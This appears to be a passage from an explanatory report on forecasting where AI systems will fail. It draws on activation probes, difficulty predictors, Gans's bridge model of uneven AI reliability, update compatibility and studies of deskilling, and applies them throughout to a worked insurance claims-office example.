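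On programming problems, probes of two small coding models' activations scored 0.90 and 0.91. But predictors that used only the words of the question scored 0.86 and 0.84, so most of that success did not require the activations.

### What probes reveal about human difficulty

Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, where the results of many school students show how hard each problem is for people. They used the same activations to predict both this human difficulty and the model's own success rate. The predictions of human difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the students' results. The predictions of the model's success were much weaker, with a correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. For GPT-OSS-20B, this correlation fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one.

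The activations therefore contain more accessible information about what students find hard than about what the model will get wrong. This may help explain why self-ratings do so badly, if a model's ratings draw on the same information. Part of the gap could come from the measurements, though. GPT-OSS-20B attempted each problem only five times, so its measured success rates are rough, and a model that solves most problems leaves little variation to predict.

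Even so, at all three settings the probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' results did. The model wrote longer chains of reasoning for problems that students found hard, including problems it solved reliably. A user who treated long reasoning as a sign of likely failure would therefore partly be measuring how hard the problem is for humans.

Probes can already save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used them to send each problem to one of five combinations of model and reasoning setting, weighing the predicted chance of success against the cost. On one set of problems, this matched the accuracy of the strongest combination at about 70% lower cost. The claims office probably could not build a probe itself, because most commercial vendors do not give customers access to activations. It would have to ask the vendor to build one and share the forecasts.

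### Training a predictor on past results

Anyone with a record of a system's successes and failures can train a predictor on it without access to the system's internals. The main choice is how to describe the tasks.

*Language Task Difficulty Prediction Through LLM-Annotated Meta-Features* (Moros-Daval, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) was an early attempt to predict difficulty from the language of the questions. GPT-4 rated questions on 11 features, such as negation, uncertainty and rare vocabulary. For each set of questions, the researchers trained a program on three-quarters of them to predict what share of a group of language models would fail, and tested it on the rest. They measured its accuracy by R², the share of the variation in difficulty that the predictions account for. An R² of zero means the program did no better than predicting the average every time.

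Predictions from GPT-4's ratings had an R² of 0.68 to 0.83 on four subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, but −0.07 on analytical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Old readability formulas, which count things like word and sentence length, did about as well on MMLU and equally badly on the LSAT. GPT-4's ratings were much better than the formulas on only a few tasks. On puzzles about who believes what, for example, their R² was 0.90, compared with −0.03 for the formulas. All these figures are for difficulty averaged over many models, which may not match the errors of the one system an office uses.

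Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead describe each task by the abilities it requires. They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it involves, or its volume. They included volume because getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, even though no sum requires more skill.

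The method works as follows:

1. A language model applies the rubrics to each question in a large collection of tests. The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks this way, after checking that the model's ratings agreed well with people's.
2. The AI system under study answers the questions. For each scale, plotting its success rate against the level demanded gives an estimate of its ability.
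3. The language model rates a new task on the same scales, and comparing these demands with the system's abilities gives a forecast.

In the researchers' example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2. If that scale measured logical reasoning, a claims manager could use this explanation to hold back other letters that require a lot of it. To forecast more accurately, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues train a program on the demand levels and the system's results.

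This method lets the order of difficulty differ between systems, which the Rasch formula does not. For one system, a letter that requires arithmetic may be harder than one that requires tact, and for another it may be easier. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues report that, across 15 language models, the method made better forecasts than predictors that work directly on the text of the question, particularly on new kinds of task.

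The scales can only predict errors that depend on the demands they measure. The word "data" would probably rate very low on a rubric for reasoning or knowledge, but the models in the Spelling Bee study nearly always missed it. Similarly, the scales would not predict a system's errors on files with two policy numbers unless someone added a scale for that feature.

### Why testing by subject can mislead

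Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested how well a model's performance on a sample of work from one subject predicts its performance on the rest of that subject. They used 31 datasets from areas such as medicine, finance and transport. Each dataset is a table in which a row might describe a patient or a flight. The researchers hid one column and asked a model to predict it from the others, without any examples to learn from. By hiding different columns, they created 316 prediction tasks.

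A task's subject was a poor guide to how well GPT-4o-mini would do on it. Only 19% of the variation in the model's scores was between datasets, and the other 81% was between tasks from the same dataset. In many tables, the model did worse than chance on one column and scored above 0.9 on another. A claims office could find that a system predicts repair costs well from its files and still learn little about whether it can predict fraud from them.

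Some of this variation has nothing to do with the model, because some columns are hard for anyone to predict from the rest. To adjust for this, Ren and colleagues divided the model's score on each task by the score of a conventional program trained on the correct answers. The share of variation between datasets then rose from 19% to 53%, so models do seem to have stronger and weaker subjects relative to what is achievable. But the 19% figure is more relevant to the manager, who has to deal with the errors that actually occur.

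The study used GPT-4o and three smaller models, and its tasks involved outcomes that no one could know for certain from the file. Performance might carry over better between claims decisions that follow from written rules. Until an office has checked this, it should test each kind of decision separately, such as whether a policy covers the damage and how much to pay.

Ren and colleagues also looked for warning signs that can be checked without knowing the correct answers. Asking a model to predict its performance from only a description of the task was useless for the smaller models and somewhat informative for GPT-4o. The spread of a model's predictions worked better, because a model often gives nearly the same probability to every row when a task is too hard for it. For GPT-4o-mini, tasks with widely spread predictions had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for all tasks. Performance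 was still poor on some tasks with a wide spread, so Ren and colleagues recommend the check only for screening. A model's confidence in individual predictions was most informative on tasks it did well overall, so it is least useful on tasks the model does badly, where the office most needs a warning.

### Tasks missing from the record

A predictor trained on past results may fail on kinds of task that the record does not contain. If the insurer starts selling a new type of policy, the predictor will still produce a probability for each letter about it, despite having no training on such letters. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that earlier predictors typically did poorly on unfamiliar tasks, but their results suggest that ability scales reduce the problem. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe trained on mathematics also works on programming. An update to the AI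 system can also make the predictor fail on familiar kinds of letter, because the record describes the old version's errors.

One can reply that the predictor only has to beat the guess people would otherwise rely on, which is sometimes easy. On the school maths problems that Dreyfuss and Raux used, human difficulty was almost useless for predicting ChatGPT's success. The probes for GPT-OSS-20B also beat a measure of human difficulty based on real exam results, which should be more accurate than most people's guesses. But both results concern familiar types of problem. To defend the reply for new types, researchers would need to compare predictors with domain experts on tasks missing from the predictors' records.

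The manager can use both, because people can often recognise that a task is new even when they can't predict how the AI will do. Suppose 20 of the month's 1,000 letters concern the new policy. The system gets 10 of those wrong, along with 30 of the other 980, and the manager has enough staff to hold back 100 letters. A predictor that rates all the new letters as safe might pick 100 old-style letters containing 20 of the 30 errors. If she instead holds back the 20 new letters and uses the predictor to choose the other 80, she might avoid all 10 errors in the new letters and 18 of the 30 in the old-style ones, or 28 in total.

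This rule works only if someone notices what is new. A clerk can see the name of a new policy, but it may take an adjuster to realise that a court ruling has changed the correct decision on an ordinary-looking letter. The scale for how unusual a task is might flag some new letters automatically, but probably not the one affected by the ruling, because its text would resemble that of many other letters.

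### Who supplies the correct answers

Probes and trained predictors must be trained on tasks with known correct answers. Self-ratings need no training, but the manager still needs correct answers to find out how often the system succeeds on letters it rates as a 7.

In some fields, answers are easy to check. A program can test whether code works, and published exams come with an answer key. In other fields, experts first have to work out the correct answers. Each problem in Akimitsu's exam had a verified answer and a full worked solution. An AI judge relied on these to grade more than 45,000 responses, and a second AI judge agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

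For the claims office, this means having adjusters decide letters themselves, preferably without seeing the system's proposals. The rarer the errors, the more letters they would need to decide. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 800 competition problems to train and adjust each probe, but 800 letters would contain only about 32 errors if the system gets 4% wrong. Collecting 200 errors would take 5,000 letters. At 15 minutes each, that is 1,250 hours of an adjuster's time, and the office might have to repeat much of the work after a major update. Decisions made before the system arrived would reduce the work, although some of them will be wrong.

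The easiest record to collect would be the staff's everyday checks of the system's proposals. But it would count every error they miss as a success, and the predictor would learn to rate those letters as safe.

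## What it costs not to know where an AI fails

A claims manager who cannot tell which letters an AI system will get wrong still has to decide whether to use it. She can lose by giving it work it does badly or by withholding work it would do well.

Suppose the system saves $6 of staff time on each letter it handles, after subtracting the time spent checking. All its errors fall on the 50 letters a month about overlapping water-damage policies. It gets 40 of those wrong, and the staff miss 10 of those errors. The table shows what the office gains each month, compared with having clerks decide everything.

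| Cost of an unnoticed error | System handles all 1,000 letters | System handles none | System handles all but the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1,000 | $0 | $5,700 |
| $700 | −$1,000 | $0 | $5,700 |

If the manager knows only the averages, she should use the system for everything when an error costs $500 and for nothing when it costs $700. Both choices make sense given what she knows, but she ends up $4,700 short in the first case and $5,700 short in the second. In the first case, claimants get wrong decisions. In the second, clerks spend time on 950 letters the system would have got right, and this loss is easier to overlook because nobody complains.

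People sometimes trust algorithms too little and sometimes too much. Anthis and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", where people abandon an algorithm after a minor error they would forgive in a human adviser, and "algorithm appreciation", where they prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. Their own participants bid cautiously. Those who had seen the tool make one error in ten offered an average of 27 cents for a chance to use it, which would have been worth 45 cents if it had worked as well for them. Some may have doubted their own ability to instruct it, though.

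### Errors on a bridge

Gans works out how much is lost by not knowing where an AI fails by modeling the AI as a bridge. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. For example, a task's position might represent how long a flat was under water, and its answer might be the right payment. The AI has the exact answer at some points, called pylons. Between two pylons, it estimates by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. If the right payment is 3 at one pylon and 7 at the next, it estimates 5 halfway between them.

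The true answer does not follow the straight line. Gans assumes that it wanders at random, and that the variance of the change between two tasks equals the distance between them (mathematicians call this Brownian motion). For a task at distance a from one pylon and b from the other, the expected squared error of the AI's estimate is then:

expected error = a × b / (a + b)

The error is close to zero next to a pylon. It is 1 × 1 / 2, or 0.5, in the middle of a 2-metre span, and 4 × 4 / 8, or 2, in the middle of an 8-metre span. The average error over a whole span of length L is L/6.

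The earlier bridge alternates spans of 2 and 8 metres, so its average span is 5 metres. But a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. This is the inspection paradox. The user's average error is therefore 6.8/6, or 1.13, while a test with one question from each span would give 5/6, or 0.83.

The more uneven the spans, the larger the difference. It disappears if all the spans are equal. If the pylons stand at random places, with an average of λ per metre, the average span is 1/λ metres, but the average span under the walker is twice that. Wherever the walker stands, the next pylon is 1/λ metres ahead on average, because pylons placed at random follow no pattern that would make one due. The last pylon is 1/λ metres behind for the same reason. The span is therefore 2/λ metres long on average, and dividing by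 6 gives the expected error for a randomly placed task:

expected error = 1 / (3λ)

With one pylon every 5 metres on average, that is 1.67, twice what a test with one question per span would show.

### When to use an AI without seeing the gaps

Whether an error of 1.67 is acceptable depends on what errors cost. Gans measures this with a number, q:

q = (value of a correct answer − value of the alternative) / cost of one unit of error

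Suppose a correct answer from the system is worth $10 to the office, a clerk's answer is worth $4 after paying for the clerk's time, and each unit of squared error costs $6. Then q is 1. If each unit costs $12 instead, q falls to 0.5. If it costs $3 because checkers catch half the harm before it reaches a claimant, q rises to 2. A higher q means lower stakes, although Gans calls q a "stakes" parameter.

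The value of using the AI on a task is 1 − error/q, on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1 and leaving the task to a person is worth 0. Someone who cannot see the gaps has to accept or refuse the AI for all tasks together. With randomly placed pylons, this "blind" user should accept it only if:

q ≥ 1 / (3λ)

On the bridge of 2- and 8-metre spans, a q of 1 means that the user can tolerate an average span of up to 6 metres. A manager who goes by the average span of 5 metres will buy the system and expect a gain of 0.17 per task, or $1.00 in the example. Her staff, who meet an average span of 6.8 metres, will lose 0.13 per task, or 80 cents. Gans predicts that organisations will make this mistake when they adopt AI based on benchmarks, and that workers will then lose trust in it. He also says that a worker may keep using the system even at a loss to the organisation, because it saves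 the worker effort. He derives these results from his model and does not test them on real firms.

### What a map of the gaps is worth

An informed user, whom Gans calls "calibrated", uses the AI only where the error is below q. On the same bridge with a q of 1, this user relies on the AI for all of every short span and for the first and last 1.17 metres of every long one, which together make up 43% of the tasks. Counting the other tasks as zero, the average gain is 0.24 per task, or $1.46, whereas a blind user would lose 80 cents.

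For randomly placed pylons, the outcome depends only on the ratio of q to the expected error, which Gans calls R and which equals 3λq. A denser set of pylons raises R, and so do lower stakes. Gans's formulas give these values:

| R | Blind user's gain per task | Informed user's gain per task | Share of tasks the informed user hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (declines the AI) | 0.18 | 35% |
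| 1 | 0 (breaks even) | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 99% |

When R is below 1, better AI and better information reinforce each other. Raising R from 0.5 to 1 gains the blind user nothing but gains the informed user 0.16 per task. Above 1, they become substitutes. Raising R from 1 to 2 gains the blind user 0.50 but the informed user only about 0.2, because the informed user was already avoiding the worst tasks. At R = 4, knowing where the AI fails adds almost nothing. This information is most valuable when the system is almost good enough to use on everything, and Gans expects mandatory human review to be most valuable at the same point.

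### Why better AI stays uneven

Doubling the number of pylons on the original bridge halves every span. The average span under the walker falls to 3.4 metres, but the spans remain as uneven as before. With a q of 1 this unevenness no longer matters, since the error never rises above 1 even in the middle of a 4-metre span. But the office may give the better system more serious work. If errors then do twice as much harm, q is 0.5 and the blind user again loses 0.13 per task, so the office faces the same relative risk as before even though the AI is twice as good.

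Developers can also make an AI's performance more even by adding knowledge where it is thinnest. Adding a pylon in the middle of each 8-metre span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres and lowers the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, which is almost as good as doubling the number of pylons everywhere. Adding it in the middle of each 2-metre span instead would lower the walker's average only to 6.6 metres. Both changes shorten the average span to 3.33 metres, so a test with one question per span would show the same improvement for each. Gans concludes that such tests give developers no reason to work on the worst gaps.

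Many current systems can also reason at length before they answer, for a higher price. Gans treats this reasoning as a second, imperfect estimate that the AI combines with its first. If the second estimate has an error of 0.5, combining the two reduces an error of 2 in the middle of a long span to 0.4. With a q of 1 and a price of 0.2, the value of using the AI there rises from −1 to 0.4. Near a pylon, where the error is already only 0.1, reasoning lowers the value from 0.90 to 0.72 because there is little to correct. An informed user can therefore pay for reasoning only where it helps, while a blind user has to pay for it on every task or on none.

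### Learning where a system works

Few users have a map of the gaps when a new system arrives, so they have to learn one by giving the system tasks and checking the results. In Gans's account, a check on one task tells the user something about similar tasks and nothing about very different ones. He assumes that the user always tests the kind of task whose reliability is most uncertain, and derives a limit on the uncertainty that remains after t checks:

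largest remaining uncertainty ≤ 4 × s² × γ(t) / (t − t₀)

Here s² is the noise in a single check, since one success or failure is only a rough sign of how reliable the system is. The term t₀ is the number of checks needed to bring the largest uncertainty down to the level of that noise, and γ(t) is the most that any t checks could reveal about the whole map. The uncertainty has to fall, because otherwise every new check would reveal a lot and the total would soon exceed γ(t).

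How fast the limit falls depends on γ(t), which grows faster when reliability depends on more features of a task. In one of the rougher cases Gans considers, and ignoring slowly growing factors, halving the limit takes 4 times as many checks if reliability depends on one feature, 16 times as many if it depends on three, and 64 times as many if it depends on five. An office that uses the system for one kind of standard letter can learn its weak spots quickly, while someone who uses it for all sorts of tasks may never learn them.

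Gans calls this result a "speed limit" on mastery, but the inequality gives a minimum rate at which uncertainty falls, so learning could be faster. A simple count is better evidence that learning is slow. If reliability depends on three features of a letter, each with ten possible values, there are 1,000 combinations. If checking one combination gives no information about the others, the office needs at least 1,000 checks to cover them all.

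Some experimental evidence supports the link between complexity and slow learning. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so players couldn't become experts on the objects and could learn only which ones Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Players earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the right answer computed, which earned nothing.

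Marvin was right 80% of the time. A player who accepted every answer would gain 4 cents for each right one and lose 16 cents for each wrong one, an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object. A player who knew exactly when Marvin failed would average 3.2 cents. Players could therefore expect to profit only if they learned something about when Marvin failed, which was easier if its errors depended on fewer features and followed a fixed rule instead of a partly random one.

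The game gave players feedback after every object. Office staff who never hear about the errors they missed are more like the developers in the 2025 trial, who went on believing that AI had made them faster.

### The abstention trap

The quickest way to learn is to test the system where its reliability is most uncertain, which means giving it tasks it may well get wrong. Few organisations would do this with real claims. Gans assumes instead that a cautious user hands over a task only if a pessimistic estimate of the error is still acceptable:

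estimated error + safety margin ≤ q

Suppose q is 1, and for some kind of letter the office's best estimate of the system's error is 0.7, with a safety margin of 0.4. The total, 1.1, is above q, so the staff decide those letters themselves, even though they expect the system would do well enough. They then get no new results for such letters, so the margin never shrinks. If the vendor improves the system and the true error falls to 0.1, the office's estimate stays at 0.7.

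In the abstention trap, people learn only from tasks they already consider safe. Gans shows that an improvement on tasks unlike those then has no effect on what they do. The claims office could withhold all 50 overlapping-policy letters from the system for years because an early version got 40 of them wrong. If the current version gets 49 right, the clerks spend about 12 hours a month, at 15 minutes a letter, on work the system could do.

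Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar problem for people who judge AI by human standards, since a manager who never uses a system sees nothing that could change her mind. Gans's users can get stuck without making that mistake, even when they draw the right conclusions from everything they have seen, because of which tasks they choose to see.

Seeing an AI improve on familiar work can lead staff to try it on harder tasks. If they notice that the new version does much better on ordinary water-damage letters, they may expect fewer problems with slightly more complicated ones, try a few, and then move on to harder ones. A vendor can help by publishing convincing evidence of what has improved.

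The trap also depends on people learning only from live work. An office can test the new version on old letters whose correct decisions it knows, without risk to any claimant. Ten letters about overlapping policies would be enough to tell a system that gets 80% of them wrong from one that gets 2% wrong. Mollick similarly advises keeping a list of tasks AI cannot quite do and retrying them with each new model.

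### When the model changes

Updates to an AI can introduce new errors as well as fix old ones. In the training experiments by Kordi and colleagues, some language models got worse at questions whose difficulty was far from that of the questions they had trained on. Gans rules this out by assuming that a new version is never worse than the old one at any task. Under that assumption, an outdated map of where the AI fails can only make people too cautious.

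Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, where the doctor still trusts it.

They tested this in the game by updating Marvin after 75 of the 150 objects, which raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors, so Marvin might now fail on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others, it also introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously got right. Players did better after the first kind of update. After the second kind, they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the pattern again.

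The game's payoffs show how a more accurate AI can earn people less. Suppose Marvin used to fail only on blue squares, which made up 20% of the objects, and now fails on 15% of the objects, none of them blue squares. A player who still accepts everything except blue squares now accepts correct advice on 65% of objects and wrong advice on 15%. That player's earnings fall from 3.2 cents per object to 0.2. In this extreme case, someone who had never learned the old pattern and accepted everything would earn more, at 1 cent per object.

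Bansal and colleagues also measured how often updates bring new errors. They trained simple programs on 200 cases each to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, then trained new ones on 5,000 cases. All the new programs were more accurate. But of the cases an old program got right, the new one also got between 40% and 76% right, a share called the "compatibility score". These figures are a poor guide to how often an update to a current language model would bring new errors, because the programs were far simpler and an increase from 200 to 5,000 cases is unusually large.

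Developers can make updates more compatible by penalising new errors more heavily than old ones during training. Bansal and colleagues found that some compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but that high compatibility could reduce it a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored this trade-off to individual users, whose gains on one data set ranged from about 4 to 60%.

A customer can at least count the errors that the new system makes and the old one didn't. Suppose the old claims system got 960 of 1,000 test letters right and the new one gets 975. The new system's 25 errors might include 5 that the old system also made and 20 that it didn't. Suppose also that the old system's errors were all in familiar trouble spots, which staff read closely, catching 90% of the errors. They skim everything else and catch only half. Staff used to miss 4 of the old system's 40 errors,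 but would now miss 10 or 11 of the new system's 25. The number of errors reaching claimants would more than double, even though the vendor could truthfully report that total errors had fallen by more than a third.

### Tasks that do not lie on a line

Real tasks differ in many ways at once, so they can't all be placed along a single line. In an appendix, Gans replaces the gaps between pylons with regions of a space with any number of dimensions, each containing the tasks closest to one known point. A task picked at random is still more likely to fall in a large region than in a small one, so the inspection paradox still holds. The factor of two and the threshold of 1/(3λ) may not hold in such a space. They also depend on measuring how far a number is from the truth, while a decision to refuse a claim is either right or wrong. An office cannot count its system's pylons, and it should not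 try to calculate its own λ.

A more serious objection is that the tasks people give an AI are not a random sample. People write most about common problems, so an AI may well have learned most about the tasks that come up most often. Users also choose which tasks to give it, and if they choose well, they will see fewer errors than a benchmark suggests. The inspection paradox then no longer guarantees that the AI will do worse in use than it did on the test.

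In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a later version of the argument, Gans (2026) states more generally that an organisation's losses exceed those on the benchmark exactly when it uses the system most for the tasks the system handles worst. Suppose a system errs on 2% of address changes, 4% of simple claims and 12% of disputed claims. Its error rate on a benchmark with equal numbers of each would be 6%. In an office that uses it for 60% address changes, 30% simple claims and 10% disputed claims, the rate would be 3.6%. If those shares were 20%, 20% and 60%, it would be 8.4%.

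This version is a weaker claim than the bridge example, but it is more useful because an office can check it with the error rate for each kind of task and how often each kind comes up. Gans recommends that providers publish results by category for this reason. The categories have to match real differences in reliability, though, and Ren and colleagues found that a language model's results varied more within a subject than between subjects.

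Being able to choose which tasks to give an AI protects people from its failures only if they choose well. The consultants who used GPT-4 on the brand case did worse than those who worked without it. People who assume an AI finds the same things hard as they do may confidently pick the wrong tasks. Users who avoid every task that once went wrong will see an excellent record, but they will miss much of what the system could do.

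### When a good average is enough

If a system is right often enough, the office may not need to know where it fails. In Gans's figures, for example, a map of the gaps adds almost nothing when R is 4. But his basic model counts only the average loss, and a few people can face a high risk even when the average is low. In the hospital example, if 10% of patients are elderly and the 98% accurate system makes all its errors on them, it is wrong about one elderly patient in five.

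The same could happen in the claims office. Suppose a new system gets 99% of letters right, and its 10 errors a month are all wrongly refused claims that a legal guardian made for someone else. The office receives 20 such letters a month, so the system proposes the wrong answer to half of them. If the staff catch three-quarters of the errors and the rest cost $500 each, the automation risk is $1.25 per letter across the office but $62.50 per guardian's letter. A manager who sees only the office-wide average has no reason to act, though she could avoid all 10 errors by having her clerks handle the guardians' letters.

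A random sample might not reveal the pattern, because 200 letters would include only about four from guardians, with perhaps two errors. To find the pattern, someone has to suspect that guardians' letters are different and deliberately test 20 or 30 of them. Deciding 20 letters by hand costs $200, at 15 minutes a letter and $40 an hour.

Concentrated errors may also do more harm than the same number spread out, if a group of people loses its income or the office ends up in court. Gans extends his model to cases where the harm from an error grows faster than the error's size. Users with little at stake then prefer the system with the better average performance, while users with a lot at stake may prefer a system that performs more evenly, even if its average is worse.

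The objection still holds for much ordinary work. If the 10 errors had no common feature, there would be no group of letters to hold back. To collect even 50 errors from such a system and look for a pattern, adjusters would have to decide 5,000 letters, at a cost of about $50,000. The errors cost $1,250 a month, so even if the search showed how to avoid all of them, it would take more than three years to pay for itself, and the vendor would probably have replaced the system by then. The objection holds even more clearly where mistakes are cheap and easy to undo. If the system only sorts incoming mail by department and a clerk can forward a misplaced letter for $3, ten errors a month cost $30, and the manager can safely ignore which letters are misplaced.

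## How using AI can erode the expertise needed to check it

The figures for the claims office so far are based on its staff continuing to catch three-quarters of the system's errors. If they caught only half, the automation risk would double from $5 to $10 per letter, even if the system got no worse. The fifth and sixth steps of the argument give a reason to expect such a decline. Staff need expertise to recognise a wrong decision, and they build and keep it by deciding letters themselves. Once the system decides the letters, they get less practice.

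### Bainbridge's plant operators

In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the same problem in industrial plants, where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched it and took over if something went wrong. Bainbridge argued that watching would leave operators less able to take over, because physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator could bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one made it swing back and forth around the target. After years of only watching, an operator might perform like a beginner. Operators would also need their skill most when they took over, because the process would probably already be behaving strangely.

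Bainbridge made a similar claim about knowledge. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

She also thought people were badly suited to monitoring. Even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operators, the operators have no good standard for judging those decisions.

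The paper is a short argument backed by a few studies, and Bainbridge did not measure how fast skills fade. A claims clerk also has more time than an operator and can put a doubtful letter aside for an hour. But a clerk who reads 25 proposals to find one error faces a milder form of the operator's boredom. An office that keeps hiring after it installs the system will eventually have no one who learned the work without it.

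### Three ways a checker can fail

Suppose a clerk approves an AI system's wrong refusal of a guardian's claim. She may have forgotten the rule about guardians (deskilling). She may never have learned it because the system always handled such letters (never-skilling). Or she may know the rule but have trusted the system without checking (automation bias). The harm to the claimant is the same in all three cases, but the office needs a different remedy for each, and researchers need a different test.

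To show deskilling, researchers have to take the AI away from experienced people and compare their work with their work from before they had it. To show never-skilling, they have to compare the unaided work of newcomers who trained with the AI with that of newcomers who trained without it. To show automation bias, they have to give people wrong AI output and find that those people accept mistakes they would have avoided on their own.

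A drop in performance after people lose access to an AI does not by itself show deskilling. If a clerk gets 80 of 100 letters right alone, 90 with AI and 80 again without it, she has lost the AI's help but none of her skill. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an OECD review found several studies in which people did better with generative AI but had no advantage once they lost it. In some of these studies they did worse than people who had never had it, and only those results suggest that using AI reduced their skill or learning.

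*AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, describes deskilling as the accumulated effect of automation bias. Each time a doctor accepts the AI's answer, her decision may be reasonable, but she misses a chance to practise.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The study compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the system arrived and 648 from the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before and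 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may explain the fall, such as the season or a change in the mix of patients. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the endoscopists had the AI on some days but not on others. If the clinics tended to examine higher-risk patients on the days with AI, there would have been fewer adenomas to find on the other days. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones.

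Even if the AI did cause the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. The researchers suggest that people who get used to such tools become "less motivated, less focused" when they have to work without them. Someone who searches less carefully without AI may still be able to search well. The effect on the patient is the same, but practice would not fix a lack of motivation or focus.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a loss of skill persists. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. In this Norwegian trial, 13 endoscopists performed about 5,000 colonoscopies in three periods: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which an endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

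| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The less experienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had it. Most of their apparent gain afterwards disappeared when the researchers adjusted for who performed each examination, because endoscopists who had found more polyps from the start did a larger share of the examinations in the last period. The researchers had expected the improvement to last, so the trial also counts against the idea that such a tool teaches people to spot polyps better.

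The Norwegian result makes lasting deskilling less likely, but it does not contradict the Polish one. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may disappear some time after people stop using it. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegians also includes a fall to about 23%. These endoscopists found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill. The less experienced endoscopists gained about a year and a half of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last period.

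Longer studies have had mixed results. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, though ordinary learning could again have hidden a loss. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose own judgment gradually dulled, which its researchers called "intuition rust". Scientific American describes accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks by the time they lost it. The results may differ because of how much of the work the machine takes over. An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and watches the screen throughout, while an accountant whose software does the whole task gets no practice.

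### What programmers learned with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them from the start. Their 52 participants knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write a full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

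Participants with the AI assistant scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. The assistant did not make participants significantly faster, though everyone who had it finished, and 4 of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question. They suggest that the people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and learned from fixing them.

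From screen recordings, they identified six ways in which people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got code first, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
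| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. This supports the objection that AI can also teach. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been better or more curious programmers. To test whether the way they used it made the difference, researchers would have to assign people to these ways of working at random.

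The experiment is also a limited test of never-skilling. In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. They learned less about one library in about half an hour, which is very different from failing to learn a profession. They might have caught up within a week of using Trio at work. But Caosun and Aral cite a study in which students who learned with ChatGPT remembered significantly less after 45 days than students who learned without it.

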